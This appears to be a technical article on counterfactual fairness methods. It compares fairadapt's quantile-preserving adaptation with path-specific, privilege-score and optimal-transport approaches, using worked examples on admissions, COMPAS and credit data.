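The trade-off follows from the model's equations. With no resolvers, fairadapt adds 0.25 to each of the five features of a person in group 1, or 1.25 in total. If that person's adapted features sum to zero, the prediction is 50%, but their original features sum to −1.25 and their real chance is 22%. Someone in group 0 with the same prediction has a real chance of 50%. Each additional resolver reduces the difference between the adapted and original sums by 0.25. It also widens the parity gap of an ideal predictor by about 4 percentage points, up to 22 points when all five features are resolving.

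Synthetic example B has two features of the same kind and a third, $X_3 = \tfrac14 X_2 + \varepsilon_3$. Plečko and Meinshausen tried every possible set of resolvers. Sets that included $X_2$ gave almost the same results with or without $X_3$, as expected, because $A$ affects $X_3$ only through $X_2$.

### How a resolver can become a proxy for A

With resolvers, the choice of outcomes used to train the predictor matters. Plečko and Meinshausen show why with a small example. Let $G$ be 1 for the favoured group and 0 for everyone else. Membership raises a feature $X$ by half a point and also raises a second feature, $R$. Only $X$ affects the outcome, through $Y = \tfrac12 X + \varepsilon$. The analyst declares $R$ resolving, so the adaptation subtracts half a point from the favoured group's $X$ and leaves $R$ unchanged.

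The original outcomes still contain the advantage. In terms of the adapted feature $\tilde X$, they are

$$Y = \tfrac12 \tilde X + \tfrac14 G + \varepsilon.$$

A regression of $Y$ on $\tilde X$ and $R$ cannot use $G$, but $R$ is correlated with $G$. The regression therefore gives $R$ a positive weight and predicts higher outcomes for the favoured group, although $R$ has no effect on $Y$.

To rule this out, Plečko and Meinshausen add a condition that they call the resolver-induced parity gap. With group 0 as the favoured group, it reads

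$$E[\hat Y_{A \leftarrow 0}] - E[\hat Y_{A \leftarrow 1}] \;\le\; E[Y_{A \leftarrow 0}] - E[Y_{A \leftarrow 0,\; R \leftarrow R_{A \leftarrow 1}}].$$

The left side is the gap in average predictions between the groups. The right side is the gap that the resolvers cause, found by keeping $A = 0$ and changing only the resolvers to the values they would have with $A = 1$. In the small example, the right side is zero.

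The worked admission example shows that the problem can be large. When the test is a resolving variable, men's higher test scores account for 2 points of the original 5-point gap in the final score. A linear regression fitted to the adapted outcomes finds $\hat Y = E + T$ and reproduces the 2-point gap. When the regression is fitted to the original outcomes, with equal numbers of men and women, it gives the test a weight of 1.75 instead of 1, and the gap in predictions is 3.5 points. The extra weight comes from effects of sex that the adaptation was supposed to remove.

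Both training sets that Plečko and Meinshausen recommend satisfy the condition, given enough data and a good enough predictor. The condition can fail when adapted features are paired with original outcomes. They called the extra condition necessary in their 2019 preprint, but in the journal version they leave the reader to decide whether it is.

The condition also applies only to predicted probabilities. In another of their examples, the two groups' average predictions differ by 0.16, the amount the resolver justifies. But nearly everyone in one group has a prediction just above one half, and nearly everyone in the other has one just below, so a yes-or-no decision with a threshold of one half accepts almost all of the first group and almost none of the second.

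### A whole variable or a single path

fairadapt lets a user exempt a variable, by making it resolving, but not a single path. Plečko and Meinshausen describe a case in which neither exempting a variable nor adapting it is right. The outcome is reoffending on parole, the protected attribute is race, and the record includes prior convictions and the amount of policing the person has experienced. Race affects convictions partly through policing, since people in heavily policed areas are more likely to be convicted for the same behaviour. An analyst may consider that route unfair but the remaining effect of race on convictions acceptable. Making convictions resolving keeps both effects, while leaving them non-resolving removes both.

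The proposed remedy, an edge-specific extension, works on individual arrows in the causal graph. For each variable, the user lists the parents that transmit unwanted bias. The algorithm then uses adapted values for those parents and observed values for the others. For convictions, the user lists policing but not race. A Black defendant's counterfactual twin therefore has the convictions expected with the policing that white people experience, but the direct effect of race on convictions remains.

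An analyst can do the same by hand in the admission example. Suppose the analyst objects to the effect of sex on grades and to its direct effect on the final score, but accepts its direct effect on the test. The man's grades become 1. His test score follows the men's equation with the new grades, $0.5 + 1 + 1.5 = 3$, and his final score is $1 + 3 + 2 = 6$. No set of resolvers gives this answer. The extension appeared in an appendix in 2020, and the 2024 software paper by Plečko and colleagues still lists path-specific effects as future work.

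In 2018, Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser proposed a different approach: finding a distribution close to the original one in which a chosen measure of discrimination is nearly zero. One such measure is the natural direct effect, $E[Y_{A \leftarrow 0,\; R \leftarrow R_{A \leftarrow 1}} - Y_{A \leftarrow 1}]$, the average effect of $A$ on the outcome that does not pass through the resolvers. In the worked example, when the test is a resolver, this effect is −3 points. Although it is called direct, it includes the effect that passes through grades.

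fairadapt's requirement is stricter. If predictions have the same distribution under both values of $A$ with the resolvers at their observed values, their natural direct effect is zero. The reverse does not hold, because the natural direct effect concerns only the mean. A predictor could give men much more widely spread scores than women and still pass.

Silvia Chiappa's 2019 method, path-specific counterfactual fairness, lets the user choose paths. It trains a variational autoencoder, a neural network that infers hidden variables from the data, for each feature that needs a counterfactual value. It can also reduce the dependence between those hidden variables and $A$ that results from unmeasured common causes. This requires an extra tuning parameter, which has no standard setting and can make training unstable.

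Plečko and Meinshausen compared the two methods on two public datasets, using their own implementation of Chiappa's. On the Adult census data, they predicted whether someone earns over $50,000 a year and treated the work-related variables as resolving. On the COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, they predicted reoffending within two years and treated the degree of the criminal charge as resolving. Neither method was better on both accuracy and the parity gap. fairadapt was much faster, taking 23 seconds on Adult against 396 for a single setting of Chiappa's tuning parameter, and 8 seconds on COMPAS against 102. Accuracy and the parity gap are both measured over groups, so the comparison does not show which method gives the better counterfactual for one person.

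### Splitting one person's difference by mediator

To use resolvers, the user must decide in advance which effects to keep. Recent work instead computes the full difference between a person and their counterfactual twin, then divides it among the mediators so that people can debate each part.

Bothmann, Boustani and colleagues (2025), in *Privilege Scores*, define a person's privilege score as the prediction in the real world minus the prediction in a "fictitious, normatively desired" (FiND) world, in which $A$ has no causal effect on the outcome. To approximate that world they use either fairadapt or residual-based warping, a rival estimator that carries over a person's rank among regression residuals. They train one model on the real data, $\hat\pi$, and another on the adapted data, $\hat\varphi$. With $x$ for a person's real features and $\tilde x$ for the adapted ones, the score is

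$$\hat\pi(x) - \hat\varphi(\tilde x) = \underbrace{\hat\pi(x) - \hat\pi(\tilde x)}_{\text{change in features}} + \underbrace{\hat\pi(\tilde x) - \hat\varphi(\tilde x)}_{\text{change of model}}.$$

The method divides the first part into privilege score contributions, one for each arrow from $A$ to a feature. It removes the arrows one by one in every possible order and averages the change each removal causes. This is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint result among contributors. The second part, the intercept, is what the listed features do not explain.

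In a fictional example, a bank predicts a 30% chance that Amina will repay a mortgage. In the fair world her chance would be 97%, so her privilege score is −0.67. Of this, −0.25 comes from the effect of gender on studying a technical subject, −0.12 from its effect on having a leadership role, and −0.30 from the intercept. The bank might defend the first two parts as legitimate consequences of her career. The intercept is harder to defend, but it does not prove direct discrimination, because it would also include the effects of mediators missing from the data and errors in either model.

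How much of the difference is attributed to the features and how much to the model depends on which changes first. Suppose the final score in the worked example gave the test a weight of 1.5 for men and 1 for women. The man would score 12 and his twin still 5, a difference of 7. Adapting his features first and then switching to the women's equation attributes 5 to the features and 2 to the equation. Switching the equation first attributes 4 to the features and 3 to the equation. Bothmann and colleagues change the features first, because adapted training data may include no one with the person's original features.

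In 2022 mortgage data from Louisiana, using residual-based warping, non-white applicants had an average privilege score of −0.25 for loan approval. The intercept accounted for −0.18, and the rest came from the loan's amount, its purpose and the applicant's debt ratio. Among Black law students, the average privilege score for passing the bar exam was −0.15, of which −0.11 ran through the admission test, the LSAT. Bothmann and colleagues infer that policies for racial equality should aim to equalise LSAT scores. That follows only if their small causal graph is right and the LSAT itself affects who passes, rather than just reflecting something else that does.

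The method is difficult to apply to graphs like the admission example, where sex affects the test both directly and through grades. Removing only one of these effects requires a partly adapted test score, such as the 3 computed above for the edge-specific extension. Bothmann and colleagues note that current software does not fully support this, and they restrict their experiments to graphs that do not need it.

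Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, divide the difference by variable instead of by arrow. Their method moves the mediators to the other group's distribution one at a time in causal order, much as fairadapt does. After each move they record how far the predicted outcome has changed, with later mediators still at their observed values. What remains after the last mediator is the direct part. For the original worked example, the two ways of counting give:

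| | Grades | Test | Direct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By arrow from sex | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| By variable, in causal order | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The two counts differ on the point that passes from grades through the test to the final score. Counting by arrow assigns it to grades, where the effect of sex began, while counting by variable assigns it to the test, the last variable before the final score. Someone deciding where to intervene would look at the first row, and someone auditing how the final score depends on its inputs would look at the second.

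Fernandes Machado and colleagues applied their method to the COMPAS data, mapping non-white defendants to the distribution of white defendants. The predicted risk of reoffending fell by 8 percentage points on average. Of these, 6 points came through the mediators, with prior offences and the degree of the charge contributing most. They present this as a description of the difference between the groups and do not claim to have identified a causal effect of race.

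fairadapt, on the same data and graph, gave an average fall of 3 points and attributed none of it to the mediators. The two methods share the idea of preserving ranks, so the discrepancy probably comes from how they estimate the distributions and how they treat offence counts and categories, where many people have the same value. Even the average split between direct and mediated parts, then, can depend heavily on the software, and the split for one defendant is likely to be less stable still.

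## In what sense is the method optimal transport?

Optimal transport turns one distribution into another with the least total movement. On a single continuous variable, fairadapt does exactly this by matching ranks. With several variables, it solves a chain of one-variable problems, which usually moves people further than necessary and gives them different values from a method that moves all the variables at once. With categorical variables, the solution with the least movement has to treat people with identical records differently.

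### One continuous variable

Suppose every man must get new grades, so that the men's grades end up with the same distribution as the women's. Countless reassignments would do this, including one that gives the best man the grades of the worst woman. To choose among them, charge each man a cost that grows with the distance between his old grades $x$ and his new grades $T(x)$, and look for the map $T$ with the lowest average cost:

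$$\min_T \; E\big[\,|X - T(X)|^p \;\big|\; A = 1\big] \quad \text{such that } T(X) \text{ has the baseline distribution.}$$

For every $p \ge 1$, a solution is

$$T(x) = F_0^{-1}\big(F_1(x)\big).$$

This is fairadapt's map for a variable whose only parent is $A$: the baseline quantile function $F_0^{-1}$ applied to the man's rank $F_1(x)$.

A swap shows why it is the cheapest. Take two men with grades $x < x'$ and two new values $y < y'$. With squared distance as the cost, giving the higher value to the weaker man costs more than keeping the men in order, by

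$$(x - y')^2 + (x' - y)^2 - (x - y)^2 - (x' - y')^2 = 2(x' - x)(y' - y) > 0.$$

So whenever an assignment reverses the order of two men, swapping their new grades improves the assignment. The optimal assignment therefore keeps all the men in order, and only the rank map does this while reproducing the women's distribution.

The solution is unique when $p > 1$, but at $p = 1$ several solutions can tie. Suppose two men have grades of 1 and 2, and the new values are 2 and 3. Raising each man's grade by one gives a total distance of 2, and so does leaving the second man's grade at 2 and raising the first man's from 1 to 3. The squared distances add up to 2 and 4, so at $p = 2$ only the first option is optimal.

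Plečko and Meinshausen offer this result as one reason to find quantile preservation plausible, because matching ranks keeps the counterfactual world as close as possible to the actual one. The next section discusses whether this closeness is any evidence of what would have happened to a person.

### Several variables

fairadapt repeats the calculation for each variable in causal order, using distributions conditional on the parents. Each step is the cheapest one for that variable, given what has already happened to its parents. Mathematicians have known chains of this kind since the 1950s as Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangements. In the classical version, each variable depends on all the earlier ones, while fairadapt uses only the parents in the causal graph.

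Joint transport moves all variables in one step, without a causal graph. It uses the transport map $T$ that minimises the average squared distance $\lVert X - T(X) \rVert^2$ over the whole feature vector. If the starting distribution has a density and both distributions have finite variances, exactly one such map exists. It is the gradient of a convex function, and such gradients generalise increasing functions to several variables.

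To see how the two approaches differ, suppose two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1 in both groups. They are independent among the men but have a correlation of 0.6 among the women. One man has $(X_1, X_2) = (1, 0)$.

If we transport $X_1$ first, his value stays at 1, because $X_1$ has the same distribution in both groups. His second value, 0, is the median for men with $X_1 = 1$, so it maps to the median for women with $X_1 = 1$, which is 0.6. His twin is therefore $(1, 0.6)$.

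In the reverse order, $X_2$ stays at 0. His first value is one standard deviation above the average for men with $X_2 = 0$. Among women with $X_2 = 0$, the standard deviation is 0.8, so his twin is $(0.8, 0)$.

The joint map multiplies his values by the square root of the women's covariance matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.6 \\ 0.6 & 1 \end{pmatrix}^{1/2} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.32 \\ 0.32 & 0.95 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 \\ 0.32 \end{pmatrix}.$$

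| Method | His twin | Average squared movement over all men |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, $X_1$ first | (1, 0.6) | 0.40 |
| Chain, $X_2$ first | (0.8, 0) | 0.40 |
| Joint transport | (0.95, 0.32) | 0.21 |

Joint transport moves the men about half as much on average, in squared distance. But it doesn't minimise each individual's movement. This man moves 0.32 under the joint map and only 0.2 under the second chain.

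All three methods reproduce the women's distribution exactly, so we cannot distinguish the methods by comparing the adapted men with the real women. The right answer depends on how the data arose. Suppose that $X_1$ influences $X_2$, that sex does not affect $X_1$, and that the second equation is $X_2 = U_2$ for men and $X_2 = 0.6X_1 + 0.8U_2$ for women. Then the man's true counterfactual is $(1, 0.6)$. If $X_1$ and $X_2$ swap roles in this model, it is $(0.8, 0)$. The joint answer is wrong in both cases. In the first, it lowers his $X_1$ to 0.95, although sex has no effect on $X_1$.

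The joint answer would also be right under the model that the matrix above describes, in which each of the women's features depends on both noise terms. But fairadapt's basic model excludes this case because it gives every variable its own independent noise term. Leaving out the causal graph therefore replaces an explicit causal assumption with one that is harder to see.

*Sequential Conditional Transport on Probabilistic Graphs for Interpretable Counterfactual Fairness* (Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic, 2025) gives an example of how much this can matter for a prediction. In simulated data, a model gives one person a score of 18.2%. The person's counterfactual score in the other group is 61.4% if $X_1$ causes $X_2$ and 56.3% if $X_2$ causes $X_1$. Joint transport gives 56.5%.

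The joint map also depends on the units. If the analyst records $X_1$ in units a tenth of the size, its squared distances become 100 times as large and count for much more in the total that the map minimizes. Converted back to the original units, the man's twin is then $(1.00, 0.60)$, almost exactly the result of the chain that starts with $X_1$. This illustrates a general result that Fernandes Machado and colleagues cite, that the chain is a limiting case of joint transport. The chain does not depend on the units, because changing them leaves everyone's rank the same.

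Each step of the chain ranks a person only among people with the same parent values, so the chain as a whole need not preserve people's order. Plečko and Meinshausen print the records of several non-white men aged 30 from the COMPAS data, before and after adapting them to the white baseline. One man's count of prior offences goes from 17 to 13 and another's from 20 to 11, reversing their order. The second man also had two juvenile felonies and his adapted record has none, which probably explains why his count falls further.

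### When the chain and the joint map agree

In the worked admission example, the man with grades of 3, a test score of 4 and a final score of 10 had a twin with 1, 2 and 5. Joint transport would have given the same twin without using the graph, because men and women in that model differ only by a shift in means of 2, 2 and 5 points, and every method discussed here subtracts that shift.

In general, the chain and the joint map agree only if each variable's new value is an increasing function of its own old value alone. In the chain, a person's new $X_2$ can depend on their old $X_1$, but their new $X_1$ cannot depend on their old $X_2$. In the joint map, a small change in the old $X_1$ must affect the new $X_2$ exactly as much as a small change in the old $X_2$ affects the new $X_1$, which is why the matrix in the example has 0.32 in both off-diagonal entries. If the two maps agree, both effects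 must therefore be zero. For continuous data, this happens when the variables' ranks depend on one another in the same way in both groups, even if the averages, spreads and shapes of the separate variables' distributions differ.

In another simulation by Fernandes Machado and colleagues, the two groups differed only by a shift of one unit in each feature. Adding a false arrow between two features hardly changed the counterfactuals, and because the groups differed only by this shift, it could not have changed them at all with unlimited data. We can therefore learn little from a test on such data about whether the graph matters.

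### The case for joint transport

*Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) develops the theory of joint transport as a substitute for a causal model, building on a 2020 proposal by Emily Black and colleagues. Their main reason is that causal models are hard to obtain in practice. Experts have to agree on a causal graph and its equations for each dataset. Algorithms can learn a graph from data, but in the worst case the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the graph doesn't determine the equations. Several causal models can also fit the same data but imply different counterfactuals.

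They also object that a causal model with the wrong equations can produce counterfactual people with impossible attributes. When they fitted a linear model to data on law students, some of the counterfactual students had a grade average above the maximum of 4.0. Transport avoids this because the counterfactuals must follow the other group's distribution. This objection applies less to fairadapt, because its default forest returns only values that occur in the baseline group. However, fairadapt still requires agreement on a graph.

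One of their examples uses body measurements of 247 men and 260 women. Bob is 190 cm tall and weighs 80 kg. Joint transport gives him a height of 177 cm and a weight of 59 kg as a woman. Matching his rank on height and on weight separately would reproduce the women's distributions of height and of weight, but could pair heights with weights in ways that are unusual among women.

In *Optimal Transport for Counterfactual Estimation*, Charpentier, Flachaire and Gallic (2023) use joint transport to compare a person with a counterpart whose features have changed along with their group. They study surgical intervention during childbirth in the United States, with the mother's ethnic origin as the attribute and the baby's weight among the features. They compare a mother with a counterpart whose baby's weight has moved to the corresponding place in the other group's distribution, because a comparison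 at equal birth weights would miss any effect of ethnic origin that operates through birth weight.

De Lara and colleagues prove that joint transport gives the true structural counterfactual under these conditions:

- No other variable in the model causes $A$, and $A$ shares no hidden cause with the features.
- A person's features and attribute determine their noise terms, as in models with additive noise.
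- The features have densities and finite variances in each group.
- The true change from one group to the other is the gradient of a convex function.

The last condition is the demanding one. Linear models in which $A$ adds a constant satisfy it, even if the features' noise terms depend on one another. So does a change that multiplies all features by the same positive factor and shifts them. De Lara and colleagues also give a simple model that fails:

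$$X_1 = U_1, \qquad X_2 = A X_1^2 + U_2.$$

A man with the values $(2, 5)$ has $U_2 = 1$, so his true counterfactual is $(2, 1)$. A chain that starts with $X_1$ recovers this counterfactual. Joint transport does not recover the true map for the whole group, because in that map the new $X_2$ depends on $X_1$ but the new $X_1$ does not depend on $X_2$.

The basic calculation also takes a lot of computation, since 10,000 people in each group make a table of 100 million possible pairs. It matches only the people in the file to one another, so a new person requires an additional interpolation step. De Lara and colleagues found poor matches for some outliers in the law school data because few similar students were available.

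De Lara and colleagues also warn about a misuse. If a classifier satisfies demographic parity, there is always some way of pairing people across the groups that makes it look counterfactually fair. In the earlier example, a predictor gives women the score $U$ and men the score $-U$. If every man is paired with a woman whose $U$ is the negative of his, both members of each pair get the same score. This pairing has the largest average squared distance of any possible pairing, but it is still a valid transport between the groups. De Lara and colleagues conclude that whoever uses such a pairing must be able to justify it.

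### What sequential transport adds to fairadapt

Fernandes Machado and colleagues wanted to combine the interpretability of one-dimensional maps with the theory of optimal transport. Their method, sequential transport, follows the causal order as fairadapt does, and it uses the same map for continuous variables. Given the same graph and perfect knowledge of the distributions, each person's twin would be the same under both methods.

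Both find the structural counterfactual if the graph is right, the noise terms are independent of one another and of $A$, and each variable increases with its own noise term in both groups. The last condition means that a person keeps the same rank when $A$ changes. In a later paper on mediation, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026) distinguish the definition of the map from its causal meaning. The map exists whenever the conditional distributions do, but it describes a causal effect only if $A$ is randomised, or as good as randomised given observed background variables, and no hidden causes link the mediators to $A$ or to the outcome.

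The differences from fairadapt are in the theory and the estimation. Fernandes Machado and colleagues show that the map exists and is unique for a given causal order if no single value has positive probability in the conditional distributions. The 2026 paper also proves that estimates of the map converge to it as the sample size grows, under conditions on smoothness and overlap.

Sequential transport estimates a conditional distribution by weighting real records instead of fitting a quantile regression. To adapt a man's test score, it finds the rank of his score among men, giving more weight to those whose grades are close to his. It then takes the score at that rank among women, giving more weight to those whose grades are close to his adapted grades. This is easy to explain, but it becomes unreliable as the number of parents grows, because few records are close on all of them. One fast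 version precomputes the distributions on a grid. With 50 grid points per variable, it would need more than 300 million cells for a single variable with four parents.

Sequential transport can also handle new people without repeating the whole calculation. That is an advantage over joint transport, but fairadapt already offered it.

### Discrete variables: when identical people get different twins

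All the uniqueness results above require continuous variables. With a discrete variable, many people share a value, and a rule that maps equal values to equal values may be unable to reproduce the baseline distribution.

Plečko and Meinshausen's example has one binary feature $X$. In the baseline group 50% have $X = 1$, and in the other group 40% do. Among 100 people from the other group, 60 have $X = 0$ and 40 have $X = 1$. To match the baseline, 10 of the 60 must move to $X = 1$, but nothing in the data distinguishes them from the other 50. Plečko and Meinshausen therefore randomize, giving each person with $X = 0$ a $10/60$, or one in six, chance of moving to $X = 1$. The 40 people with $X = 1$ keep their value.

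Latent quantiles give the same answer. A person with $X = 0$ could have any rank between 0 and 0.6 in their own group. In the baseline group, ranks up to 0.5 correspond to 0 and higher ranks to 1, so one sixth of the person's possible range, from 0.5 to 0.6, corresponds to 1.

For a variable with $m$ ordered values, Plečko and Meinshausen solve a transport problem that lets people with the same value go to different places. Let $q_i$ be the probability of value $i$ in the person's own group given their actual parent values, and $b_j$ the baseline probability of value $j$ given the adapted parent values. They estimate both with forests. The unknown is a table $\Pi$, whose entry $\Pi_{ij}$ is the share of people who go from $i$ to $j$:

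$$\min_{\Pi \ge 0} \; \sum_{i,j} \Pi_{ij} C_{ij} \quad \text{such that} \quad \sum_j \Pi_{ij} = q_i, \quad \sum_i \Pi_{ij} = b_j.$$

The cost matrix is $C_{ij} = |i - j|^p$, and every $p > 1$ gives the same unique solution. A person with value $i$ then receives value $j$ with probability $\Pi_{ij} / q_i$.

Plečko and Meinshausen sort unordered categories, such as occupations, by the share of baseline-group members in each category who have the outcome $Y = 1$. They assume that the same order holds in the other group, and then treat the variable as ordered. Two occupations can be neighbours in this order because similar shares of women in them earn over $50,000, even if the jobs have nothing else in common. A man's counterfactual occupation would then be close to his own in earnings but not necessarily in the kind of work.

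If no order makes sense, they give every change the same cost: $C_{ij} = 0$ if $i = j$ and 1 otherwise. The choice of cost matters for individuals. In an invented example, 20 of 100 men are at a low level, 30 at a middle level and 50 at a high level, while 30, 40 and 30 of 100 women are at those levels.

| Move | Men, cost $\lvert i-j \rvert^2$ | Men, equal cost for every change |
|---|---|---|
| High to high | 30 | 30 |
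| High to middle | 20 | 10 |
| High to low | 0 | 10 |
| Middle to middle | 20 | 30 |
| Middle to low | 10 | 0 |
| Low to low | 20 | 20 |
| **Men who change** | **30** | **20** |

Both columns reproduce the women's distribution. The ordered cost moves more men, but none by more than one level. The equal cost moves as few men as possible, but it moves one in five of the men at the top level to the bottom. The equal cost can also allow several optimal solutions. When two categories have too many men and two others have too few, every way of moving the surplus men into the categories with too few has the same total cost, so a man's counterfactual category may depend on which solution the software finds.

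Randomisation weakens the fairness guarantee. A person and their twin receive exactly the same prediction when variables are continuous and quantiles are preserved, but with discrete variables only the distribution of predictions is the same, which is Kusner and colleagues' original definition of counterfactual fairness. Two men with identical records can get different twins and different predictions, and the same man can get a different twin if the analyst reruns the program with a new random seed.

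### Why not average over the draws?

One alternative is to replace the random draw with its average. In the binary example, everyone in the non-baseline group with $X = 0$ would get $1/6$. This can be sensible for a numerical prediction, because the group's average becomes $0.4 + 0.6 \times \tfrac{1}{6} = 0.5$, the same as the baseline group's average.

It fails when the result has to be a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the outcome equals $X$. The 60 people with a value of $1/6$ are still identical, so any deterministic rule must give them all the same decision. The group's positive rate stays at 40% if that decision is no, which leaves the original gap, and rises to 100% if it is yes, which is twice the baseline rate. Only a rule that treats identical people differently can produce the baseline rate of 50%.

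The problem is lost information. If $X$ records only whether a test score was above zero, everyone with a positive score looks the same. The score itself would distinguish them, and their ranks would determine their twins without a random draw. An analyst who has the original measurement should therefore adapt that measurement before applying the threshold.

The choice of baseline determines whose values are randomised, since fairadapt leaves baseline records unchanged. In the example, one in six of the people with $X = 0$ in the non-baseline group is changed to $X = 1$. If the groups' roles were reversed, one in five of the people with $X = 1$ in the former baseline group would be changed to $X = 0$. Plečko and Meinshausen note that when the baseline is the advantaged group, randomisation can act as "positive discrimination", which some may accept.

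They also sketch a way to spread the randomisation across both groups. The analyst adapts the data twice, once to each baseline, and gives both versions of every record to two predictors. One predicts the outcome in the first baseline world and the other in the second, and the final prediction is their average, which no longer describes either world.

### Categories in sequential transport

Sequential transport originally also used a random draw for categories. Fernandes Machado and colleagues fit a model that predicts the category in the target group, apply it to the person's adapted parent values, and draw a category with the predicted probabilities. The draw does not use the person's own category. In the binary example, everyone would have a 50% chance of each value. On average, 50 of 100 people would change, compared with 10 under fairadapt's plan, and half of those with $X = 1$ would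 switch to $X = 0$. This gives the group the right distribution, but the twin's value for this variable depends on the person only through the adapted parent values.

Fernandes Machado, Charpentier and Gallic (2025), in *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, propose a method that requires neither a random draw nor an order among the categories. It replaces each person's category with a list of probabilities, one for each category, which a classifier predicts from the person's other features. These lists lie in the simplex, the set of all lists of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. The method then moves one group's lists so that their distribution matches that of the other group's lists.

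It can do this in two ways. One takes logarithms of ratios between the probabilities, treats the results as normally distributed, applies the joint Gaussian map and converts the output back to probabilities. The other matches people in one group to people in the other, with a cost based on the ratios between their probabilities.

Their example is loan purpose in German credit data, with the categories cars, equipment and other. For one woman with an equipment loan, the classifier predicts probabilities of 11%, 79% and 9%, in that order. The Gaussian version gives probabilities of 16%, 70% and 15% for her counterfactual as a man. The matching version pairs her with three men, two of whom, with a combined weight of about 0.91, also borrowed for equipment.

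The lists are continuous, so two people rarely share one and the map needs no randomness. But the calculation no longer uses the person's actual category, and the result depends on the classifier. For one borrower with a car loan, a simple classifier gives 41% for cars and 42% for equipment, while a boosting model gives 61% and 13%. As with averaging, the method can distinguish people only by their other features. Plečko and Meinshausen's binary example has no other features, so everybody in the group would get the same list.

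The Gaussian version can also miss the target distribution when a classifier is confident and many of its probability lists lie near the edge of the simplex. Fernandes Machado and colleagues mapped women's marital status in the Adult data to the men's distribution, which is 62% married, 27% never married and 12% separated. With the more detailed of two logistic classifiers, the women's adapted shares averaged 67%, 25% and 8%. Rare categories may need merging before the method works, and the calculation becomes slow for large datasets.

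Some uses need a single category, for instance because the next variable in the causal graph depends on it. Fernandes Machado and colleagues then suggest either sampling from the list, which brings back the random draw, or taking the category with the highest probability. The second option is deterministic but can distort the category shares. If every adapted woman had the average list of 67%, 25% and 8%, they would all be classed as married.

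## Can data reveal one person's counterfactual?

Data can reveal one person's counterfactual only if we add an assumption about how that person's values under $A = 0$ and $A = 1$ are related. Data can show how grades vary among men and among women, but not which of the women's grades a particular man would have had. fairadapt chooses one by assuming that he keeps his rank.

### The quantile preservation assumption

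Plečko and Meinshausen state the assumption for every variable except the protected attribute and the resolvers. Write $U_V^{a}$ for a person's latent quantile on a variable $V$ in the world where $A = a$. Quantile preservation means that

$$U_V^{1} = U_V^{0}.$$

Under this assumption, the counterfactual value of a continuous variable is the adapted value $\tilde v$ that fairadapt computes. We can compute $\tilde v$ from the two conditional distributions without the assumption, which we need only to claim that $\tilde v$ is the value this person would have had.

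Statisticians call this a cross-world assumption because it concerns the joint distribution of one person's values in two worlds, and we only see one of them. If the noise terms are additive, it is equivalent to assuming that a person's noise terms are the same in both worlds. Plečko and Meinshausen say the cross-world assumption is "not testable, not even in principle".

### Two models that fit the same data

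For example, suppose $U$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and independent of sex, and women's scores are $X = U$. Two possible models for men's scores are $X = 1 + U$ and $X = 2 - U$. In the second model, a higher $U$ raises a woman's score but lowers a man's.

| A man's observed $X$ | fairadapt's answer | Truth if $X = 1 + U$ | Truth if $X = 2 - U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
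| 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

In both models, the women's scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and the men's are uniform between 1 and 2. A larger sample would only give more precise estimates of these two distributions, and an experiment that assigned $A$ at random would produce the same distributions. The average effect of $A$ is 1 point in both models, but in the first the effect is 1 point for everybody, while in the second it ranges from 0 to 2 points.

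A man with $X = 1.9$ is at the 90th percentile of men, so fairadapt gives him the women's 90th percentile, 0.9, whichever model is true.

Bodik (2026), in *Retrospective Counterfactual Prediction by Conditioning on the Factual Outcome*, proves a general version of this problem for a treatment that is as good as random given the observed covariates. Two models can have the same distribution of outcomes with treatment and the same distribution without it, and differ only in how the two outcomes correlate within a person. Such models imply the same observed data, but they can give different expected counterfactuals for someone whose actual outcome we know.

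### What a wrong assumption costs

Most real cases probably lie somewhere between perfectly preserved and perfectly reversed ranks. The following calculation shows how the error grows in between. Suppose a person's noise term is standard normal in each world, and the two terms are jointly normal with correlation $r$. We know the man's noise term $n_1$ and want the one he would have had as a woman, $n_0$. There are three obvious guesses:

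- Quantile matching guesses $n_1$. Its mean squared error is $E[(n_0 - n_1)^2] = 2(1 - r)$.
- The group mean ignores everything about him and guesses 0. Its error is 1.
- The best possible guess is $r n_1$, with an error of $1 - r^2$.

| Correlation $r$ | Quantile matching | Group mean | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
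| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With a correlation of 0.9, quantile matching is nearly as accurate as the best possible prediction. At 0.5, it is no more accurate than predicting the women's average for every man, and below 0.5 it is less accurate.

In the worked admission example, the man had a final score of 10 and his fair twin had 5. If each of his three noise terms has a correlation of 0.5 with its counterpart in the women's world, we should expect only half of each to carry over. His expected grades as a woman are then 0.5 and his expected test score is 1. His expected final score is 2.5, with a 90% range from about −0.4 to 5.4, so the expected fall is 7.5 points instead of 5. The average fall across all men is still 5, because men who did badly given the values of their parent variables lose less than fairadapt estimates.

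If fairadapt used the best guess, $r n_1$, instead, the adapted men would no longer have the same distribution as the women, and demographic parity would fail. The guesses are bunched around the mean, and at $r = 0.5$ their variance is only a quarter of the women's. Any method that must reproduce the women's distribution has a larger error than the best guess. Among such methods, quantile matching has the smallest error whenever $r$ is positive. Drawing at random from the correct conditional distribution gives an error of $2(1 - r^2)$, which is 1.5 at $r = 0.5$. Quantile matching is therefore a reasonable choice for making a fair training set, but the case for it is weaker when someone wants to know what would have happened to them.

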